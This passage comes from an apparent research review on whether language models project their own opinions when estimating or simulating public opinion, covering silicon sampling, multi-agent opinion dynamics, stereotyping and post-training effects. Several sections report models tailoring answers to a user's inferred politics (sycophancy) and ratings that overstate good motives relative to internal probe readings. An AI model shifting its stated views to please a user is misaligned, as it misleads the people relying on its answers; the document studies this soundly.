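Kim and Lee hid part of the data and tested how well the system could predict it.

| What the researchers hid | Correlation with actual shares | Estimates within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.68 | 17.5% |

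The system is therefore good at filling gaps in the data on questions the survey has already asked. For example, the survey data on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry cover only 2006 to 2018, but the system's estimates for earlier years closely followed other organisations' polls. For questions with answers from several years, a simple trend line for each question was about as accurate as the system. The system was most useful for questions with only one year of data, from which no trend can be calculated.

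Opinion is much harder to estimate on questions that the survey never asked. The system's estimates correlated with actual opinion at 0.68, so it could usually tell popular opinions from unpopular ones, but only about a third of the estimates were within 10 points of the actual share. A larger model, GPT-4o, did only slightly better. Given a person's demographic details and ten related answers, it predicted 70% of individual answers to unseen questions correctly, compared with 67% for the researchers' own system.

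Survey data did not help equally for all groups. Predictions were less accurate for racial minorities than for White respondents, and for people with less education or income, although the differences were fairly small. The system also underestimated how much people disagree within most demographic groups.

Kim and Lee compared the General Social Survey with other polls, a check that is relevant to every study in this section. In 579 cases, another organisation had asked what appeared to be the same question in the same year. The two surveys differed by 11 points on average, partly because of differences in sampling and design, so the choice of survey could change a projection weight considerably. For years without General Social Survey data on a question, the system's estimates differed from the other polls by 12 points, only slightly more than the surveys differed from each other.

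Adding survey data also changes where errors can come from. When the system fills in missing answers to a known question, people's recorded answers largely determine the estimate, and Alpaca never states an opinion that could influence it. For an unseen question, the system has to rely on what similar wording has meant in the past. Errors on unseen questions could reflect associations in Alpaca's training data, but Kim and Lee don't report whether those errors favour one side.

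### The size and direction of the errors

The table summarizes the main results. Only the Russian example includes answers to the same question both with and without a named group. In that example, the answer for the group erred in the direction away from the answer given without a named group.

| Source | Group and topic | Error or accuracy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | US voters' opinion of Harris | Median 10 to 15 points | Too favourable in all nine configurations |
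| Parikh and colleagues | US voters' opinion of Trump | 5 to 8 points for two polls, up to 15 for another | Depends on the poll |
| Durmus and colleagues | Russians who disapprove of sex between unmarried adults | 43 points | Too high, away from the model's default answer |
| *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | Values in 66 countries and regions, with no country named | Average score of 0.862 for GPT-5 | Not measured |
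| Powdthavee and Geiger | Perceived support for climate action in 125 countries | 4.6 points for Claude, 13.2 for GPT-4o mini | Mixed for Claude, almost always too high for GPT-4o mini |
| Shor and colleagues | US Republicans on 30 policies | Median 19 to 34 points, depending on the model | Too conservative in nearly all models |
| Kim and Lee | Americans on questions the survey never asked | 17.5% of estimates within 5 points | Not reported |

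## Do a model's own opinions shape the people it simulates?

In silicon sampling, researchers ask a model to answer a survey question many times, each time as a different person, and count the answers as if they came from real respondents. Shor and colleagues simulated 17,000 Americans this way. The model never states what percentage of the population holds a view, so its own opinion can affect the result only through the answers it gives for other people.

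### How silicon sampling works

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-3. A typical study now has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a survey that recorded each respondent's characteristics, such as age, education and party.
2. They turn each respondent's characteristics into a short persona prompt.
3. They give the model one persona prompt along with the survey question and its answer options, and record one answer.
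4. They repeat this for every respondent and compare the simulated answers with the real ones.

*Tastes without distinction* (2026) follows this procedure with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate cultural tastes, at a temperature of 1.

Argyle's team simulated how Americans voted, and the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at more than 0.9, but the persona prompts included each person's party. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, describe a follow-up study that left out party and ideology. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly over 60%, so much of the early success came from including details in the prompts that strongly predict a person's vote.

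The car ban shows how a model's opinion could enter a silicon sample. Suppose 400 of 1,000 survey respondents support the ban, and a model that favours it simulates all 1,000. For a random quarter of them, the model gives its own answer, and for the rest it gives the respondent's actual answer. The sample then contains 250 + 0.4 × 750 = 550 supporters, or 55%. A stated estimate with a projection weight of 0.25 gives the same result.

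A sample with 55% support could have many other causes, so researchers also need to know how the model answers without a persona. Some recent studies collect these answers as a baseline for judging how much personas help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats each question without a persona as many times as the survey had participants, and *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) removes the demographic details from otherwise identical prompts. The same baseline could show whether errors in the simulated answers lean towards the model's default answers.

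A model's default answer can depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far models' answers to 30 highly partisan questions were from Democrats' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the distance was 0.26 by default and between 0.27 and 0.32 when the user claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American. It rose to 0.68 when the prompt suggested a conservative user. A default answer is therefore a reasonable measure of a model's stated opinion only if the prompt contains no political cues.

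### Agents that return to the model's default opinion

The most direct evidence comes from simulated discussions, in which researchers assign each agent an opinion and track whether and how it changes. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) is the strongest test of whether agents drift towards the model's own view, because the researchers also asked the models for their opinions without assigning any.

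The researchers used six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and twelve statements such as "Abortions should be legal" and "Pizza is better than sushi". Two agents run by the same model each received an opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), in the form of a short monologue the model had written earlier. They then exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions, then removed the question from the conversation so it couldn't affect what followed. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting opinions.

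For most statements, the agents' opinions moved towards a single point regardless of where they started, usually within a round or two. This point was often close to the opinion the model gave when it wasn't assigned one. It was near the scientific consensus for questions such as whether the earth is flat, and near the middle of the scale for matters of taste. Some agents didn't fully adopt their assigned opinion even before the discussion began.

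Persuasion by the other agent can't easily explain all of this movement, because some pairs start with the same extreme opinion and neither agent has been told to argue for anything more moderate. A general tendency to agree can explain some of it. The researchers tested for this by also using the opposite of each statement. An agent that thinks Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky should reject the claim that Bach is not greater. With DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral with its safety training removed, agents tended to agree with both versions of some statements, and on those topics they ended up well above the model's default opinion.

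Brockers and colleagues then fitted an equation that divides each change of opinion into a response to the other agent, a pull towards a fixed opinion on the topic, a tendency to agree, and the influence of the first opinion expressed. The pull towards a fixed opinion explained more of the changes than any other influence in all six models. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok, however, the estimated effect of the other agent tended to be larger. Agents run by these two models also changed their opinions least, and Grok's didn't move closer together at all.

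The researchers also changed Mixtral's opinion on climate change by training five versions of it, each on 725 Telegram messages. The messages for each version took a different position, from strongly rejecting to strongly agreeing that climate change is an important issue. The opinion the agents moved towards shifted in the same direction as the training, but only the agents of the version trained on the strongest rejection moved towards disagreement. This is better evidence about a model's own opinion than the test by Choi and colleagues, who inserted opinions into the conversation. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because each version's agents also received a matching opinion in the prompt, and the untrained Mixtral showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

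The opinions that simulated people converge on match the model's default opinions only approximately. Brockers and colleagues compared the two across twelve statements but did not calculate how much of a persona's error the default opinion accounts for. They had no human discussions for comparison, so their results show that simulated people move towards the model's view, but not how much less real people would have moved.

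### A shared opinion in larger groups

The same kind of convergence occurs in larger groups. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a network and let them exchange views for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The agents usually reached a near-consensus. The DeGroot model, a classic theory of group opinion, assumes that people repeatedly average their neighbours' views, so the final consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions. It correctly predicted whether the agents would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism tended to end in favour. The researchers attribute this to Gemini's biases, but they inferred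 those biases from the outcomes rather than asking Gemini for its own opinion.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured the size of such a pull. They simulated groups of 30 agents that wrote social media posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Before each post, an agent received a reminder of its assigned opinion and up to ten posts from its neighbours. Software scored every post from −1 (against a statement on the topic) to +1 (for it). The researchers then tested how well eight equations predicted the scores. The most complete one is

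next opinion = λ_self × current opinion + λ_neigh × neighbours' average + λ_0 × starting opinion + λ_b × *b*

The four weights add up to 1, and *b* is a single opinion shared by all agents. The neighbours' average can give more weight to like-minded neighbours, but this made almost no difference to the predictions. The table shows the fitted values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range across models and topics | Llama 3.1 on climate change |
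|---|---|---|---|
| λ_self | Weight of the agent's current opinion | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.653 |
| λ_neigh | Weight of its neighbours' opinions | 0.004 to 0.17 | 0.018 |
| λ_0 | Weight of the opinion it was assigned | 0 to 0.04 | 0.020 |
| λ_b | Weight of the shared opinion | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.309 |
| *b* | The shared opinion | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.675 |

Suppose that a Llama agent and all its neighbours start at −0.5 on climate change. The agent's next opinion is

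0.653 × (−0.5) + 0.018 × (−0.5) + 0.020 × (−0.5) + 0.309 × 0.675 = −0.14.

The agent has moved most of the way to neutral even though everyone it hears from shares its original view. If the others move the same way, the whole group will be at +0.11 after the next step and eventually settle at about +0.60. In the long run, the assigned opinion therefore has a weight of only about 6% in this equation, and the shared opinion has the other 94%.

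Including the shared opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for Llama and by 56 to 66% for Qwen. It helped Gemma on two topics but not on climate change, where the simpler equations were already accurate. Including the agents' starting opinions hardly helped. On several topics, the best predictions came from an equation that left out social influence.

Probine and colleagues estimated *b* from the discussions and did not ask the models for their opinions, so *b* may not be the model's own opinion, and λ_b may not be something like a projection weight. They warn that *b* may also reflect the prompts, the typical language of a topic and the scoring software. All nine values of *b* are positive, meaning that agents moved towards agreement with the statement on every topic. A general tendency to agree would produce the same result, and the researchers didn't use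 opposite statements to rule this out. A simple check would be to ask each model for its opinion on the three statements without a persona.

### Newer models don't all behave alike

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared six models, most of them more recent. Ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and filled in a six-item questionnaire after each round. Their personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, started with opinions spread evenly from −0.8 to +0.8. In a control condition, the agents filled in the same questionnaires without hearing from one another.

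The table shows the standard deviation of the agents' opinions after 20 rounds, which was 0.47 at the start.

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In five of the six models, the agents' opinions grew more alike even without discussion. For Claude Opus 5, discussion made almost no difference, so influence between agents can't be the cause. GPT-4.1 was the exception: its agents moved further apart without discussion, whereas a pull towards one shared opinion would have brought them together.

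A stronger persona can also keep agents on their assigned side. When the researchers used committed supporters and opponents instead, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion. With discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents stayed on their original side, while all of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents still did.

These results only partly agree with those of Probine and colleagues. An equation with one shared opinion fitted best for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but one that gives weight to each agent's starting opinion fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because they showed agents their own recent answers. The study has no separate measure of the models' opinions of the subsidies, so the agents may have been moving towards the model's opinion or towards the middle of the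 scale.

### Simulated partisans are too partisan

Most silicon samples involve no discussion, and their best-documented errors are not simple projection. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys. The table shows the results for one survey, which asked about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the value for real people, so 1 is a perfect match.

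| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Real people often combine liberal views on one issue with conservative views on another, but simulated people do this much less often. The simulated parties are too far apart, and views within each party are too similar. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the largest errors on every measure.

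Projection alone can't produce this pattern. Suppose that a share *D* of Democrats and a share *R* of Republicans support a policy, and a model that also supports it projects its opinion onto both parties with weight *w*. The gap between its simulated parties is

[(1 − *w*)*D* + *w*] − [(1 − *w*)*R* + *w*] = (1 − *w*)(*D* − *R*).

The gap shrinks as the projection weight grows, because everyone moves towards the same answer. With a weight of 0.25, a real gap of 30 points would become 22.5 points. But GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated gap was more than twice the real one.

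A model that stereotypes groups could still be projecting its own opinions too. In the earlier example of exaggerated party differences, 75% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported a policy, and the model estimated 95% and 25%. If the model also favours the policy and projects this view with a weight of 0.25, its estimates become 96% and 44%. The Republican figure is almost exactly right, but only because the two errors cancel. An accurate result for one group therefore doesn't rule out projection. To detect this combination, researchers would need to ask the models for their own opinions, which Bang and colleagues did not do.

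A model can also erase differences of opinion by giving everyone the same answer. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) simulated 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey. On a question about political violence, the real average was 1.53 and the simulated average was 1.00, the lowest possible score, so nearly every simulated respondent rejected violence completely. Most real people also reject it, so the model may have given everyone either its own answer or the most common one, which are the same here. Across 27 questions, the simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the errors were about twice as large for immigration as for moral questions.

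### Personas that disagree with their party

Researchers have tried to make simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, adding life stories or telling the model to avoid party lines. Bang and colleagues found that these changes mostly make the answers more random. In the survey described above, 8.1% of real people's answers switched sides when researchers asked again ten days later. With these changes, between 14.9% and 18.1% of Qwen's simulated answers switched sides when it was asked again.

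Their own method gives each persona stable reasons to differ from its party. It randomly assigns the persona a level of interest in politics, the importance it places on six values such as tradition and security, and positions on particular issues relative to its party. One persona, for example, is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate policy, and is noticeably more liberal on bank regulation. Personas with little interest in politics differ from their party more often, as research suggests real voters do. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the results to match the survey's totals for each party.

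With these personas, only 7.4% of Qwen's answers switched sides, and the correlations between opinions on different issues were more realistic. The researchers measured each method's error by how far its correlations were from those of real people. At 90% of human consistency, their method had an error of 1.65 and the best alternative 2.15, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. Their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed, because their method had a higher error than a simple instruction to vary the answers (2.22 against 1.91) when both used party totals.

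The remedy is of little use for studying projection because its last step replaces the model's figures for each party with figures from real people. This would remove any average error towards the model's opinion without revealing that the error existed.

### How simulated people respond to new information

Some researchers use silicon samples to predict how people will change their minds. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters discussed five policy areas and answered the same questions before and after. They gave two models a persona for every voter and three other models personas for 100 of the voters, then asked the models the questions with and without a balanced briefing.

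The differences were clearest on five questions about people in the other party, such as whether they think clearly. The table shows the average change on a 0-to-10 scale, where a positive number generally means more hostility.

| Respondents | Change |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

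A researcher using GPT-5.1 would conclude that balanced information makes people more hostile, while one using Llama would greatly overestimate how much more tolerant it makes them. Wali and Tayyab call the cause "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of responding to the briefing, which would be stereotyping rather than projection.

The results for GPT-5.1 don't look like political projection. Hostility rose by about the same amount among simulated Democrats (0.37) and Republicans (0.41), and by more among independents (0.69). If the model had projected a preference for Democrats, its simulated Republicans should have become less hostile towards them. But Wali and Tayyab didn't measure the models' own views of either party.

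The size of the changes is also uncertain. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility among simulated voters fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. That is more than three times the effect the whole event had on real voters. Much of the measured change may come from adding any long text to the prompt. The real voters also joined moderated discussions and questioned experts, whereas the models in the main test only received the briefing.

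### Where simulated samples match people

Simulated people are more realistic when the model is given the real person's starting opinion. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person's final opinion from the same comments, the person's starting opinion and a detailed persona.

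Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant error in either direction. On a five-point scale, all the average differences were between −0.06 and 0.12. This is good evidence against a strong general lean, but it doesn't rule out projection on particular topics. A model might favour basic income and oppose penalty shootouts, and errors towards these opinions could cancel out. The researchers did find differences on individual topics that cancelled out in the total, but they had no separate measure of the models' opinions to compare them with.

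Individual predictions were less accurate, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.90 points. The models generally gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. They also predicted changes of opinion that were too frequent and too small. When they weren't given people's real starting opinions, none of the models could reliably simulate either the starting or the final opinions. This is a problem for simulated discussions, in which every round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one.

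Other studies have found that simulated averages can be close to real ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT's simulated feelings towards social and political groups were, on average, close to those of American survey respondents, but varied too little. In another, simulated answers closely followed American polls on partisan questions but not on non-political ones. More information about each person also helps. A team led by Joon Sung Park built agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans, and these predicted people's survey answers nearly as well as the people's own earlier answers did. Agents given only demographic details did worse.

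In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (October 2026) tested whether the newest models have closed the remaining gap. They used a 68-question survey about work, answered by 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 47 ordinary language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the distributions, correlations and group differences in the real data. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. A standard statistical method that generates artificial answers from other employees' data, without a language model, scored 0.824. The newest model did significantly worse than an earlier one in 5 of 10 product lines and significantly better in none.

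A second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models, so with samples of this size, the audit can't show that the best simulated answers are worse than real ones. The survey is also poorly suited to detecting projection, since a model has no job to have opinions about.

The audit does show how little a profile can reveal about a person's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of text. All 14 predicted an individual's answers worse than the percentages of other employees who chose each option. Even a statistical model fitted to real employees' profiles improved on those percentages by only 1%. Party and ideology reveal much more about political opinions, as the early voting studies showed. But where a profile reveals little, the model has to rely on something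 else, which could be its knowledge of the population, a stereotype or its own default answer.

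## What could explain the errors, and how could projection be identified?

A model that favours a car ban and overestimates public support for it may be projecting its own opinion onto the public. At least four other processes could produce the overestimate.

| Explanation | Why a model that favours the ban might overestimate its support |
|---|---|
| Projection | The model's own opinion raises its estimate. |
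| Common cause | Supporters of the ban wrote too much of the training text, so the model both favours the ban and treats it as popular. |
| Pull towards 50% | The model lacks good information and gives a figure closer to 50% than the actual share. |
| Stereotypes | The model associates the named group, such as city residents, with support for the ban. |
| Favourable descriptions | Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, taught the model to describe people kindly, and supporting the ban sounds considerate. |

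Several of these may be at work at once, but the model's own opinion affects its estimate only in the first.

### When an opinion and an estimate share a source

People can show a false consensus effect without consulting their own opinions. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes a simulation in which each agent estimates other people's opinions from those of its eight nearest neighbours. As an agent moves closer to others who agree with it, its estimates increasingly match its own opinions.

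A model could judge how common an opinion is from its training text, as these agents do from their neighbours. Parikh and colleagues suggest that skewed training data may explain why models overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) showed in *Social Priors* that training a model on text about other people can change both what it expects of them and how it acts. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use chatbots. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The copies then played a trust game, in which a player can send up to $10 to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. When the partner was an unfamiliar person, the copy trained on exploitative users expected less money back and sent less.

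Kumar and colleagues changed the descriptions of other people, and the model's own behaviour changed as a result. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude from the results that the less generous model was projecting its own behaviour onto its partner. However, the model's behaviour and its expectations didn't always change together. When the partner was a chatbot user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both copies expected about $15 back, but one sent $8.60 and the other $3.70. In a second model, OLMo, training changed how much the copies sent to a stranger but hardly changed what they expected back.

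Models might also adopt an opinion because it seems popular. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that models are extremely sensitive to the human behaviour described in their training data, and considers whether they treat something as correct because people endorse it. If so, a model's opinion would match its estimate of what most people think because the estimate had influenced the opinion.

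### A pull towards 50%

People tend to overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. In one Gallup poll, Americans estimated that more than 20% of the population was LGBT, when the actual figure seemed closer to 3%. One explanation is uncertainty-based rescaling: people who are unsure of a percentage combine what they know with a prior expectation about such percentages, which draws their estimate towards that expectation. If the expectation is 50%, a simple version is

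estimate = 50% + *k* × (actual share − 50%).

At *k* = 1 the estimate is accurate, and at *k* = 0 it is always 50%. With *k* = 2/3, a view that 20% of people hold gets an estimate of 30%, and one that 80% hold gets 70%.

Suppose two models estimate in exactly this way but disagree about a statement that 20% of people accept. Both estimate that 30% accept it.

| | Model that accepts the statement | Model that rejects it |
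|---|---|---|
| Actual share on the model's side | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated share on its side | 30% | 70% |
| Apparent bias | False consensus, +10 points | False uniqueness, −10 points |
| Apparent projection weight | 0.125 | −0.5 |

Neither model's opinion played any role in its estimate.

Asking many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose half of the statements have 20% support and half have 80%, and a model overestimates support for the unpopular statements and underestimates it for the popular ones. If the model always sides with the minority, it accepts the unpopular statements and rejects the popular ones, so Krueger and Clement's correlation between answers and errors would be +1. If it made the same estimates but always sided with the majority, the correlation would be −1.

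But a pull towards 50% can't move an estimate past 50%. If 40% of people support the car ban, the pull alone can't produce an estimate of 55%. It also can't explain estimates of about 60% for Harris, whose favourability was slightly below half in the polls.

Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, make a similar argument about people. In two of their experiments, 45% of the faces shown were Black, but participants' average estimate was significantly above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that people notice and remember members of minorities more easily, and that rescaling is only part of the explanation. People's estimates of how many others agree with them can also be far above 50% when the true share is low. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants thought that about two thirds of others would give the same answer, even when almost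 nobody did. Dawes's argument gives the same estimate for someone who knows only their own answer.

For about 80% of its minority views in the common-sense tests, the average model wrongly answered that most people agreed with it. Pulling estimates towards 50% without random error would not produce these mistakes, because the estimates would stay below 50%. But the models answered only yes or no, so small random errors could have put many estimates on the wrong side of 50%.

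The pull may also be towards a different number. The models in the Stanford stories often answered about 60%, and a strong pull towards 60% could raise an estimate for the car ban from 40% to 55%. A model may give some numbers more often because they are common in its training text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that "50" is much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers, while "100" is especially common in newspaper articles.

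### Stereotypes of groups

Stereotyping exaggerates the differences between groups, whereas projecting one opinion onto every group makes them more alike. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much of the variation in survey answers is explained by group membership, both for real people and for answers simulated by four models. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated the importance of group membership for nearly every combination of question and group, and the most capable models did so at least as much as the smallest.

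Researchers are less likely to confuse stereotypes with projection if they ask the model about the whole population, or about groups that tend to disagree with it, such as Republicans.

### A habit of seeing good motives

Some models attribute better motives to people than humans do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the clinic never provided. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, a model whose internal workings researchers can examine, rated four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

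When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated concern for others as a motive about one point higher than people did on a six-point scale. It rated self-interest about one point lower, and a wish to harm was also lower. Four Claude models showed a similar pattern. But when the doctor stayed silent, Gemma rated every motive lower than people did, including the good ones, so it doesn't describe everyone favourably.

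A low rating for malice could mean that the model detects little malice, or that it detects malice but doesn't report it. To distinguish these, Wu and Shi examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

1. They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, with four versions of each that differed only in the person's stated motive.
2. For each motive, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that distinguishes texts with that motive from other texts.
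3. They gave Gemma the story about the doctor, applied the probe just before the model wrote its rating, and recorded both results.
4. They converted both results to a scale on which 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing one.

The table shows the results when the doctor reported the fraud to the compliance office.

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
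|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two bad motives, the internal readings and ratings were both low and did not differ significantly, so Gemma's ratings don't seem to understate malice that it has detected. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings, which suggests that the ratings exaggerate those motives.

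The probe for a wish to harm passed several checks. Its reading rose to at least 0.90 when the story stated this motive outright, and a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge raised both the reading and the rating by about 0.2. The probe for self-interest was less convincing, because a sentence about the two doctors competing for a job raised the rating by 0.50 but the reading by only 0.03. This probe may miss self-interest that a story only implies.

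Any linear probe detects information along only one direction in the activations, so a reading near zero doesn't rule out that the model represents the motive in another way. The size of the gap between readings and ratings depends on which texts define zero, but the result for good motives held with all three definitions that Wu and Shi tried.

The study can't show that post-training causes the favourable ratings. Wu and Shi also tested Gemma without post-training, but that version's ratings varied too little for a useful comparison. Its internal readings of a wish to harm were no higher than the post-trained version's, which is some evidence that post-training did not remove a stronger signal. Wu and Shi also didn't ask the models for their own opinions or how many people hold a view, so the study is evidence of how models describe others, not of projection.

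### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Wu and Shi compare their results with an earlier finding that language models assume people are more rational than they are. In that 2024 study, researchers asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems with known human answers. The rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the average payout over many plays. People's actual choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step, but at only 0.28 when it answered immediately.

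The researchers also asked the models for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and asked them to choose as if they were participants. The results were very similar in all three tasks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) later found that reasoning models choose the gamble with the highest expected gain by default. This looks like projection, because the models choose rationally and expect people to do the same. But a model may calculate the expected values and give the result as its answer whether it is asked to choose or to predict.

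People also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, so models could have learned the assumption from human writing. In a second task, the researchers asked models to infer what a person likes from the options that person chose. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each revealed a preference, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. However, choices between gambles are not opinions on public issues, which this work did not measure.

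Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each with one version before post-training and one after, on how well they predicted human decisions in repeated games such as bargaining. The versions without post-training did better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but the post-trained versions usually did better in single-round games and lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave, which helps when people's behaviour is close to that ideal.

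*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less accurate after post-training when tested on data from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The average effect was small but grew in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Post-training could make estimates too positive, but it could also bias them in other ways. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found more praise, agreement and optimism in simulated group conversations than in human ones. Pohl and colleagues, however, suggest that post-training may explain why simulated people gave too many neutral answers. Post-training also shapes the opinions models state, so it could be a common cause of a model's opinion and its estimate of other people's opinions.

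### A test with models that disagree

The two-part test described here is this reference's own proposal, and no one appears to have run it. In the first part, researchers ask several models the same survey questions, using separate conversations for each model's own opinion and its population estimate. They then fit the equation

estimate − actual share = question term + model term + *w* × own answer.

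A model's own answer is the proportion of conversations in which it says yes, from 0 to 1. The question term is the same for every model on a given question. It accounts for errors that all the models share because of, for example, a common stereotype, an inaccurate survey or an equally strong pull towards 50%. The model term accounts for a model's tendency to give high or low percentages on every question.

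The coefficient *w* is the projection weight from the earlier formula, which implies an error of *w* × (own answer − actual share). The actual share is the same for every model on a given question, so the question term absorbs its part of the error, leaving *w* × own answer.

In the car ban example, where the actual share is 40%, if a model that favours the ban estimates 55% and one that opposes it estimates 30%, the weight is 0.25. If the pull towards 50% described above were the only source of error, both models would estimate about 43% and the weight would be zero. If one model has a stronger pull than the others and also sides with minorities more often, the weight could still reflect the pull rather than projection. Researchers can prevent this by adding a term that lets the effect of the actual share differ between models.

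*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* used a similar method with people, comparing errors across political groups in a regression with separate terms for each participant and policy. Very liberal people underestimated support by 22 points and very conservative people by 33. Most of the error was therefore common to both groups, and only the 11-point difference between them fits a false consensus effect.

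The test needs questions on which models disagree. Most models lean left, so political questions alone may not provide enough disagreement, and researchers should also ask about matters such as taste and etiquette. Models can err in opposite directions on the same question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used a survey in which 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Projection could explain Claude's error only if Claude itself doubted that vaccines are safe, which researchers could check by asking it.

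A positive weight would not prove projection. Models learn from different text, and one that learned from more text by supporters of car bans may both favour a ban and overestimate its support. Giving some weight to one's own answer can also be reasonable, by Dawes's argument, so researchers should check whether each model's estimates would be more accurate with a lower weight.

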